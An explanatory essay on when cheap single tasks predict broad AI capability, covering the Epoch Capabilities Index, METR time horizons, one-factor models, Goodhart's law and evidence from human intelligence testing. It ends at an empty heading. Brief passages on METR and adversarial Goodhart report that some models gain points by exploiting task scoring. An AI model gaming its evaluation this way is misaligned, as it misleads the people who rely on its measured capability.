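# When cheap single-task proxies predict broad AI capability and when they break down

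## What a single-task proxy is and how it is judged

A single-task proxy is one inexpensive test that people use to estimate how well an AI model would perform on many other tasks. Most of these models are large language models, which take in and produce text and can operate software when connected to the right tools. Researchers usually measure them with benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule) and with agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps on a computer toward a goal. The performance a proxy is meant to predict is called its target, which can be broad, such as the average over forty benchmarks, or narrow, such as skill at breaking into computer networks.

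Proxies are appealing because measuring the target directly is slow. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models on long software tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose and adjust the software that links a new model to its tools, then launch six runs of every task, around 1,000 runs in all. Then they check, by program and by hand, for runs in which the model gained points by exploiting the scoring. The runs should take a day, but with restarts, repairs and reviews, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. METR does not get to every release, and in May 2026 it still had no measurement for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Question-and-answer benchmarks are cheaper, but their costs vary widely. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) found that an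 average question about faulty data tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a question about world religions.

Some proxies are very simple. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of one repeated symbol and asked how many symbols there were. They scored each model by its counting capacity, the longest string it counts exactly in more than half of its attempts. The programmer Simon Willison asks new models to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, and anyone can judge the picture in a few seconds. Developers have long measured how well a model predicts held-out text, which is text kept out of its training. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so lower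 is better.

Pretraining loss is measured early in a model's development, when developers train a network to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Post-training is all the training that comes afterward, including training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. A proxy measured on the base model cannot reflect anything that post-training adds or damages.

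A model family is a group of models from one developer that share architecture, data and training methods. Models in the same family are not independent pieces of evidence, which complicates the statistics. Suppose one developer's ten models all do well at both counting and long software tasks, and another developer's ten all do badly at both. Scores on the two tasks would be strongly related across all twenty models, but that relation might come from a single difference in the developers' training data. The counting score might be useless for choosing among the ten models from either developer.

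### Four uses of a proxy

How good a proxy has to be depends on its use. Ranking models is the least demanding use. A buyer choosing the best of eight models for a job needs only a roughly correct order, not the size of the gaps between them.

Estimating a model's target score from its proxy score requires a conversion curve, fitted on models with known scores on both, and an estimate of the typical error. A proxy can rank models perfectly and still give estimates that are twenty points off if the curve was fitted on an older generation of models.

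To track progress over time, the curve relating the proxy to the target has to stay the same as models change, and often it doesn't. A test that every new model passes can't measure further improvement, and a new training method can raise the target without changing the proxy. Equal steps on the proxy also have to correspond to roughly equal steps in the target, or an apparent acceleration may come only from the proxy's scale.

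A proxy can also help decide whether a model needs further testing, especially a full evaluation. A full evaluation is an expensive test of a dangerous capability, with expert tasks, good tools and serious effort to draw out the model's best performance. For this decision, errors near the cutoff matter much more than average accuracy, and some are much worse than others. An unnecessary evaluation wastes some weeks of work, whereas a missed model may be released with a dangerous capability that nobody looked for. To set the cutoff sensibly, a developer would have to know how often models below it have the capability anyway. That rate is hard to estimate without a fair number of models that have the capability.

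### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To judge a proxy, one needs a measurement of the target. For general capability a common choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model from the research organization Epoch AI. The difficulty it addresses is that different models have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took over a solution from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Every model $m$ has a capability $C_m$. Every benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1, links them to the expected score:

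$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that moves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ECI on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep test suits a cutoff because it separates models well near one level of capability, though it barely separates them elsewhere. A shallow test is worse for a cutoff but better for tracking progress over several years.

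A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, starting from a guess and adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the known ones. Ho and colleagues did this by least squares on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs, but many models had taken several benchmarks, which let the fit place all the benchmarks on one scale. The scores don't determine that scale's zero point or unit, because adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a central one. The current version covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, each with at least four scores,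 according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on it. That depends on using a logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well while stretching some gaps and shrinking others, so the order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them. Ho and colleagues also concede that no single number captures a model's capability. For example, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has an overall ECI of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks it trails by 164 to 167, so someone who chose a programming model by overall ECI would have picked the weaker one.

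### The METR time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and takes an average of the successful times as the length of each task. For every model it then fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate $p$ as

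$$h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve. With a 50% horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With $\beta = 0.5$ it is only seven and a half.

The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, though people often misread it as how long the model can work alone. A two-hour horizon also doesn't give a model an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. By May 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite had too few long tasks. In November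 it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of them was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. A proxy that predicts the older horizon well may therefore predict little about how well a model does work that calls for judgment.

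### Rank correlation and partial correlation

Studies of proxies often report a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how far two tests put the same models in the same order. The usual version is Spearman's rho. If there are no ties among $n$ models, and $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Take five invented models, with their ranks from lowest to highest in parentheses:

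| Model | General capability (ECI) | Symbols counted | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 (1) | 20 (1) | 9 (2) |
| B | 130 (2) | 30 (2) | 6 (1) |
| C | 140 (3) | 45 (3) | 30 (3) |
| D | 150 (4) | 90 (5) | 70 (4) |
| E | 160 (5) | 60 (4) | 150 (5) |

Counting and time horizon differ by one rank on four of the models, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Counting therefore looks like a good stand-in for long software tasks, but the two measures may agree only because better models are better at everything. Each has a rank correlation of 0.9 with general capability.

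A partial correlation is the correlation left between two scores once a third is held constant. For scores $x$ and $y$, with $z$ held constant,

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here that gives (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05, so someone who already knew the ECI of these models would learn almost nothing about their time horizons by having them count.

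If A instead counts 30 symbols and B only 20, counting has a rank correlation of 0.8 with general capability and 0.9 with time horizon, and the partial correlation rises to 0.69. A now beats B at both counting and software tasks despite its lower ECI, so the two measures share something that the index lacks. Swapping one pair caused this change, so partial correlations from a handful of models should be treated with caution.

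Dai and Fan found that, with the ECI held constant, counting capacity had a partial correlation of 0.74 with the METR time horizon over 24 models, but only 0.30 with WeirdML and 0.07 with Balrog, a benchmark of computer games. Its raw correlations with all three were high. The METR time horizon is now one of the 59 inputs to the ECI, so holding the current index constant also removes a little of the horizon itself. The same overlap inflates the correlation between the ECI and any of its own benchmarks proposed as a proxy for it, because the benchmark is partly being correlated with itself.

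A proxy with a partial correlation near zero can still be useful. If a new model has no ECI yet, a five-minute test that tracks general capability gives an early indication of it. The partial correlation matters when someone claims that the test measures a particular skill separately from general capability. Neither the partial correlation nor the rank correlation is enough to decide which models to examine further. In the table, the rank correlation is 0.8, but a laboratory that could run only one full evaluation and chose the model that counts best would examine D and miss E, which has the longest time horizon.

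### Predictive validity

A proxy has to work on models that have taken only one of the two tests, so it should be judged by its predictive validity rather than by correlations among models that have taken both. Krumdick and colleagues take this term from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. By this standard, a test of general ability is as good as its predictions of performance on other tasks. They repeatedly fitted their method on 55 models from a pool of 65, then used the other ten models' answers on some tasks to predict their performance on different tasks.

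Ho and colleagues ran a similar but smaller check. They took the models with a known METR time horizon, used about 60% of them to fit a line predicting the logarithm of the horizon from estimated capability, and tested the line on the rest. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The combined capability score reached 0.85. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, reached 0.75 alone, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and a high R² is easier to get with so few. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which is odd because it is a coding benchmark and the time horizon mostly measures software work. The small number of models may be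 part of the reason there too.

A random split like this is also somewhat lenient, because models from one family can land on both sides of it. Dai and Fan used a harder split that held out whole developers, so they tested predictions on companies whose models were not used in the fit.

Predicting benchmark scores well does not show whether the best model is good enough for a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the organization's standard for an employee.

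## The statistics of letting one task stand for many

A single test can predict performance on many others only if models that do well on it tend to do well on the rest. The English psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern among schoolchildren in 1904. Children with high marks in classics tended to have high marks in French, mathematics and even music. He explained it by a general factor, a single dimension that affects performance on every test, and called it *g*. His mathematics also works for AI models, whether or not one accepts his explanation.

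### The one-factor model

Put every test on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the models in a study. The one-factor model divides a model's score on test $j$ into two parts:

$$x_j=\lambda_j\,g+\sqrt{1-\lambda_j^2}\;s_j$$

Here $g$ is the model's position on the general factor and $s_j$ is a part specific to that test. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the specific parts have no correlation with $g$ or with one another. The number $\lambda_j$ is the test's loading, which is its correlation with the general factor. Two tests then have only $g$ in common, so the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

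$$r_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j$$

In a one-factor model, the predicted correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings on the factor. In Spearman's 1904 data, classics had a loading of 0.96 and music 0.65, so the predicted correlation was 0.62. The actual correlation was 0.63. For French and mathematics, with loadings of 0.88 and 0.75, the predicted correlation was 0.66 and the actual one was 0.67.

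Suppose a cheap task has a loading of 0.9, and each of a large number of benchmarks has a loading of 0.7. The task correlates 0.63 with any one benchmark, so it accounts for only 40% of the variation in that benchmark. It does much better at predicting their average, because averaging cancels most of the specific parts and leaves the general factor. The average of $k$ such benchmarks has a loading of

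$$\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\lambda^2}}$$

The average of nine benchmarks has a loading of 0.95, and the average of forty has a loading of 0.99. The cheap task correlates 0.85 with the average of nine and 0.89 with the average of forty. Adding more benchmarks cannot raise this correlation above 0.9, the cheap task's own loading. A proxy that correlates strongly with a broad index may still predict any particular benchmark only moderately well.

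The proxy gives no information about the specific parts of other tasks. Two models with the same $g$ will do equally well on the proxy, apart from differences in the proxy's own specific part, even if one knows far more chemistry. If a hazardous skill has a loading of 0.4 on $g$, even a perfect measure of $g$ would correlate only 0.4 with that skill.

If the one-factor model is right, the partial correlation between two tests, with $g$ held constant, is zero. In practice, researchers have to hold an index such as the ECI constant instead, and any index measures $g$ imperfectly. For example, if two tests have loadings of 0.9 and the index has a loading of 0.95, the tests have a partial correlation of 0.29 even though they share nothing except $g$. Dai and Fan's partial correlation of 0.30 between counting and WeirdML is about that size, so it may only reflect the index's imperfect measurement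 of $g$. Their 0.74 for counting and the METR time horizon is too large for this explanation, unless the index's loading is far below 0.95. It suggests a group factor, a skill that some tests share and others don't.

The cheap task's correlation of 0.85 with the average of nine benchmarks is the starting point for the next four calculations.

### Noise in the proxy

A short test gives a somewhat different score each time a model takes it. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that does not come from chance. Noise in a proxy test multiplies the test's correlation with broad capability by the square root of its reliability.

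Suppose models' true success rates on a proxy average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the proxy has twenty questions, chance adds an error of about 10 points to each score. The reliability is then 0.67, and the correlation with the target falls from 0.85 to 0.70. With two hundred questions, the error shrinks to about 3 points and the correlation rises to 0.83. Adding questions is easy when the test is cheap. Noise in the target lowers the correlation in the same way, but is usually more expensive to reduce.

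Measurement error lowers the observed correlation, and Spearman corrected for this by dividing that correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. According to *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), he invented factor analysis while trying to make this correction. The corrected figure helps in deciding whether a longer version of the test would be worth writing, but it overstates how well the existing short version will predict anything.

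### A narrow range of models

Correlations depend on how much the models differ. Let $u$ be the spread of proxy scores in a narrower group, as a fraction of their spread among all models. If the same straight line relates the proxy to the target in both groups, with the same scatter around it, the correlation in the narrower group is

$$r'=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With $r=0.85$ and $u=0.3$, this gives a correlation of 0.44. The scatter around the line stays at 0.53 standard deviations of the target, but the predictable differences shrink from 0.85 standard deviations to about 0.26, so most of the difference between these models is now scatter. Less drastic selection also has a large effect. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth of models have 41% of the original spread and a correlation of 0.55.

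Although the correlation is lower, the proxy's typical error in estimating the target is the same as before. That error is small enough to estimate roughly how good a new model is, but it is larger than the gaps between this month's five best models, so the proxy can't rank them reliably.

Tests can also narrow the range themselves, because a benchmark loses its variance when the best models approach the maximum score (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Noise adds to the problem of a narrow range. A twenty-question proxy that correlates 0.70 with the target across all models would correlate only about 0.28 in a group with 30% of the spread.

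### Pooling model families

Suppose one developer's three models score 20, 30 and 40 on a proxy and 30, 25 and 20 on the target. Another developer's models score 70, 80 and 90 on the proxy and 80, 75 and 70 on the target. The correlation is 0.89 across all six models but −1 within each developer's three, so anyone who used the proxy to choose the best model from either developer would choose the worst one on the target.

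When models from several families are pooled, the covariance between two tests is the covariance between the family averages plus the average covariance within families. The first term can be much larger than the second. Suppose the family averages on the two tests are perfectly correlated, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, while models within each family scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.4 on each test and no correlation between the two. The pooled correlation is then 1/1.16, or 0.86, even though the proxy can't predict which models in a family will do better. Detecting this requires calculating the correlation within families too, which takes several models from each.

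Release dates can have the same effect as families, because later models are better than early ones at nearly everything. Krakauer took 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, removed the linear trend over time from each benchmark's scores, and correlated what remained. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and all ten pairs of benchmarks stayed positively correlated. The fall was probably a little larger, because the first principal component (the weighted average that captures the most variation) accounted for 90% of the variance, which implies an average raw correlation of about 0.87 rather than 0.82. Either way, time explains only a modest part of the agreement among these benchmarks.

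### Targeted optimization

Developers can raise a proxy score by training on similar questions or by choosing the best-scoring version of a model. Suppose the resulting gains have no effect on the target, vary between models independently of their original scores, and have as much variance as those scores. The proxy's variance then doubles while its covariance with the target stays the same, so the correlation is divided by $\sqrt{2}$. A correlation of 0.85 would fall to 0.60.

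A proxy with a reliability of 0.5 would lose exactly as much, but adding questions would recover the loss. Adding questions doesn't help here, because a model that has trained for the test gets an inflated score every time.

The result depends heavily on the gains being uneven. If every developer gained the same fifteen points, the correlation would remain 0.85, so a study of correlations would not reveal a problem. But the old conversion curve would overestimate every new model, and a fixed cutoff would send too many of them for further testing. If weaker models gained most, the spread of proxy scores would shrink and the models' ranking on the proxy might change.

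### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) divides the law into four variants, which overlap with the four failures above but don't match them one to one.

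In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing high scorers also selects for lucky noise. A model two standard deviations above average on the proxy should be about 1.7 standard deviations above average on the target if the correlation is 0.85, but only 1.4 if it is 0.70. Anything the proxy measures that the target doesn't share has the same effect as noise, even if the test is perfectly reliable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest variant to beat because Bayesian statistics shows how far to discount a high score. A narrow range of scores also belongs in this category if it comes from selecting on the proxy, because the relation between proxy and target has not changed.

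In extremal Goodhart, the relation between the proxy and the capability changes at extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for. Extremal Goodhart is easy to confuse with the effect of a narrow range, because both cause problems among the highest-scoring models. But the old conversion curve still gives correct estimates on average when the only problem is a narrow range, which isn't true in extremal Goodhart. A developer who fits a curve to last year's models and applies it to a much stronger one runs this risk, and has no data from models that strong to correct the curve.

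Causal Goodhart arises when somebody intervenes because of a correlation without knowing what produces it. Pooling models across families makes this mistake easy to make. If good training data improves both counting and software skill, developers with better data will do better at both. A developer who sees the correlation may then train its model to count, which would improve only its counting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in reward models, networks that predict how people would rate an answer. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model can come to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting for high predicted ratings then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant do not count an overlooked common cause as causal Goodhart unless somebody intervenes. They note that without intervention, the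 proxy works over the whole population but has no correlation with the goal among cases where the common cause is the same.

An intervention can weaken a proxy even if it raises scores on every test. In another of their examples, a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, which helps them on two different tests. Differences in those skills were one reason the two sets of scores correlated, so if every student now has them, the correlation will probably fall. Something similar could happen if all developers taught their models to follow answer formats perfectly.

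Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. A clear case is targeted optimization by a developer that wants a high published score. The standard illustration is a story from colonial India, in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. A laboratory that privately tests its own model has less reason to cheat, though it may still have accidentally trained the model on similar questions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also applies the term to a model that manipulates the measure used to score it. The models in that paper's experiments were too weak to do this, but stronger models do it in the runs where METR catches them exploiting the scoring.

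The effect of optimizing a measure depends on how large its rare, extreme gaps from the goal are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves this and shows that a long tail in the distribution of gaps favors Goodhart's law. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimization of the measure does not help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. For a capability test, a long tail would mean that a few models gain enormously on the proxy alone, perhaps because they memorized the answers. The highest scorers would then be mostly those models, even if the proxy worked well for the rest.

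### Evidence from human testing

Psychologists have argued about simple tests of general ability for a century. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) concluded from his theory that any test measures general ability, $g$, as well as any other with an equally high loading on it, and that even "the most ridiculous" stunts would do. He called this the indifference of the indicator. On this view, counting symbols could be a reasonable test of an AI model's general capability if it had a high loading.

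The condition about loadings matters most, and Spearman's figures show how much loadings can vary. Among 114 children of about 12 or 13, very different tests had similar loadings: 0.89 for finding opposites, 0.79 for recalling a short story and 0.74 for drawing inferences. But a test of relations in time had a loading of only 0.32 in another study, and finding opposites had a loading of 0.37 in a third. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the test versions and the groups of people differed. Still, an opposites test evidently has no fixed loading, and there is no reason to expect a counting test to have one across generations of AI models.

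The review *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that, in a standard adult intelligence test, the subtests with higher loadings generally predicted school grades and class ranks better. As its title indicates, the parts of test scores unrelated to $g$ also have some predictive value.

Spearman could also detect group factors. If four tests share only $g$, then $r_{13}r_{24}=r_{14}r_{23}$, because both sides equal the product of all four loadings. When he applied this to two pools of arithmetic tests and two pools of general ones, the two sides differed by 0.254, about eleven times the probable error, so the arithmetic tests had something in common beyond $g$. For tests of mechanical ability, he found a large correlation beyond what $g$ explained among 172 boys and none among 184 girls, and he wondered whether the boys had acquired the shared skill by playing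 with mechanical things. Two tests can therefore share a skill in one population but not in another, possibly because the populations' training differs.

Studies of practice on intelligence tests bear directly on targeted optimization. Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, combined 64 studies in which 26,990 people took a set of intelligence tests twice. For each set, they compared the tests' $g$ loadings with the gains on the second attempt. After corrections for noise and other distortions, the correlation between loadings and gains was −1.06. No correlation can be below −1, so they read it as −1.00 and concluded that the gains contained no $g$. Branwen (2014), in *What does it take to show IQ gains?*, quotes their results at length.

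That conclusion is stronger than the correlation can support. Suppose a test with a loading of 0.5 gained 0.4 standard deviations, a test with a loading of 0.8 gained 0.3, and all the others fell on the same line. The correlation would be −1, but the line would predict a gain of 0.23 for a pure measure of $g$. A correlation of −1.06 is also impossible, which suggests that the corrections may have gone too far. Other results in Branwen's extracts are evidence for the same conclusion and don't have this difficulty. In one, a test's loading dropped from 0.46 to 0.39 after nine hours of practice, so it had become a worse measure of general ability. Branwen uses the research to explain why a memory exercise seemed to raise intelligence in studies that relied on a single test.

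Using new questions only partly removes the advantage of having taken a test before. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports that people who retake an identical test gain about 0.4 standard deviations on average, compared with a little over 0.2 on an alternate version. When the new questions differ only on the surface, the gains are often almost as large as on the identical test. Replacing one repeated symbol with another in a counting test may be such a surface change.

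### What kind of thing a general factor is

A general factor ($g$) could be a real cause of test scores or only a summary of them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. Temperature causes a set of thermometers to rise together, whereas an economic index only summarizes how companies are doing. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes the causal reading of $g$ as the most common one among psychologists, but after a century they still don't agree on what the cause is.

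Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman's, showed that overlapping skills could produce the same correlations as a single general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills. One test draws on 64 of them at random and another on 49, and each score is the sum of the skills involved. On average, the tests share 31.36 skills, which gives a correlation of 31.36/√(64 × 49), or 0.56. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 gives the same figure. In general, a test that uses a fraction $p$ of the skills behaves as though it had a loading of $\sqrt{p}$ on a general ability, although Thomson's model contains no such ability.

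Tredoux thinks this refutes much less than Thomson supposed, because a small skill that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, and Thomson's fractions are loadings under another name. Other critics point out that recalling digits forward and recalling them backward should involve nearly the same skills, yet the two tests often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence behind such criticisms is robust.

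They favor a third explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier to learn, and better reasoning helps with learning new words. The abilities can start with unrelated limits and still end up positively correlated. If these effects are all equally strong, the model implies exactly the same covariances as a single-factor model with equal loadings.

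The reason test scores correlate matters once someone trains a model for the proxy, though it makes no difference when predicting the scores of similar models. If a common cause produces the correlations, training on the proxy alone should leave other scores unchanged. If tests draw on overlapping skills, that training should also improve scores on other tests that use the same skills. Under mutualism, where skills strengthen one another as they develop, the benefits could spread further as training continues. Correlations among existing models can't show which explanation is right, so finding out requires experiments that train one skill and measure the others.

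The dispute is more complicated for AI models, because their developers choose many of the causes. Krakauer suggests that a shared architecture would make the factor more like a mechanism, while shared training text would make it more like a statistical by-product. After removing the first principal component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found an average correlation of −0.24 among the remainders and interpreted the mostly negative correlations as a sign of specialization beneath the general factor. But that component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it forces each model's five remainders to add up to nearly zero. Five quantities with equal variances that add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25, whether or not models specialize. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and hard science questions remained positively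 correlated, as did school arithmetic and short programming problems, and group factors would produce this pattern.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for model size (the number of adjustable values in the network). Psychologists' methods don't account for size because human test-takers have no equivalent. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities, plus measurement error, determine the scores. When Kearns fitted it to a large public collection of results, the dominant factor disappeared. The model also predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that extracts principal components and ignores measurement error. If Kearns is right, a developer comparing two language models of the same size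 may learn little from a cheap test that tracks the dominant factor.

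## How strongly benchmark scores agree across models

If AI models differ mainly in one general ability, models that score well on one benchmark should also tend to score well on very different ones. To check this, researchers collect a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and measure how strongly the columns correlate.

### One dominant dimension

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, gathered scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual skill. The first principal component, roughly an average of all eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, a model's position on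 the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its training compute.

Those models are now obsolete, but later surveys of much stronger ones have given similar figures. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, using only benchmarks that had at least five models in common with each of the others, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (Its short summary of the same analysis counts 15 benchmarks.) When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. The median is more reliable than the correlation for any single pair, because two unrelated tests compared on five models would reach a rank correlation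 of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used a larger sample of 156 models with scores on ten benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests under the same conditions. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. It was the only factor they kept after parallel analysis, which compares each factor with what random numbers in a table of the same shape would produce.

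Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the same company's leaderboard, as of July 6, 2026, to examine whether tests of paid work measure anything that academic tests don't. The main analysis covered 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so a few models appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (command-line work), and two tests of conversational agents. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The economic benchmarks correlated almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other.

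Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. One predicted that the first factor would account for more than half of the common variance (the variance that benchmarks share), and it accounted for 74.5%. Another hypothesis, about release dates, held only in part. The first factor followed release date closely, as Zhu expected, but removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 points, just short of the 15-point threshold, so Zhu recorded that part as a failure. The hypothesis that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor failed more clearly, because parallel analysis again kept only one factor. The last hypothesis held, at least with the best-fitting statistical methods, because several factors predicted scores on an economic benchmark slightly better than a single index did.

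Correlations and percentages of variance look like separate findings, but they are nearly the same one. If each of $k$ benchmarks has a correlation of $r$ with every other, the first principal component's share of the variance is

$$r+\frac{1-r}{k}$$

Epoch AI's correlation of 0.73 over 17 benchmarks would give the first component about 75% of the variance, the same share that Haznitrama and colleagues found. Zhu's 79.4% over twelve benchmarks implies an average correlation of about 0.78. Because of the second term, small sets of benchmarks exaggerate the general factor a little. Five uncorrelated benchmarks would still have a first component with 20% of the variance.

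### What is left after the first dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explains about half the variance, much less than in the other surveys. It uses scores from the data behind the ECI, but only for benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. This selection probably makes the models more alike than in the other surveys, while the benchmarks are more varied and include tests of video and computer use. Many scores were also missing and had to be estimated from the five most similar models, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

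The second component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. It has large positive weights on The Agent Company (office tasks in a simulated software firm), two tests of operating a computer through its screen, and a test of building factories in the game Factorio. Its large negative weights are on video understanding, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. A model high on this component is better at working as an agent, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general capability would suggest, though it can still beat a generally weaker model at vision.

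Epoch AI links this pattern to Anthropic's decision to focus on agentic coding. Because all the extreme models come from two companies, the component may describe a difference between two model families rather than a trade-off that every developer faces. The difference has lasted. In Lee's comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on software engineering benchmarks despite having a lower overall ECI.

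The number of further dimensions depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models with a more permissive rule. Prediction is a more useful test for someone choosing a proxy. Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. Their plain average explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors also improved predictions for the academic benchmarks, on average by slightly more, so the extra information was not specific to economic work. With methods based on decision trees, which fitted worse overall, the plain average predicted the economic benchmarks better than the three factors did.

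Tests that differ more from the usual benchmarks may fall outside the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models versions of three psychological tests, and the combined score correlated 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. But one of the three, a multiple-choice test of choosing the picture that completes a grid of patterns, correlated only 0.09 with that average. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so this result doesn't establish that the two are unrelated. The picture test correlated 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract patterns, though on only six models.

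### Old models and new ones

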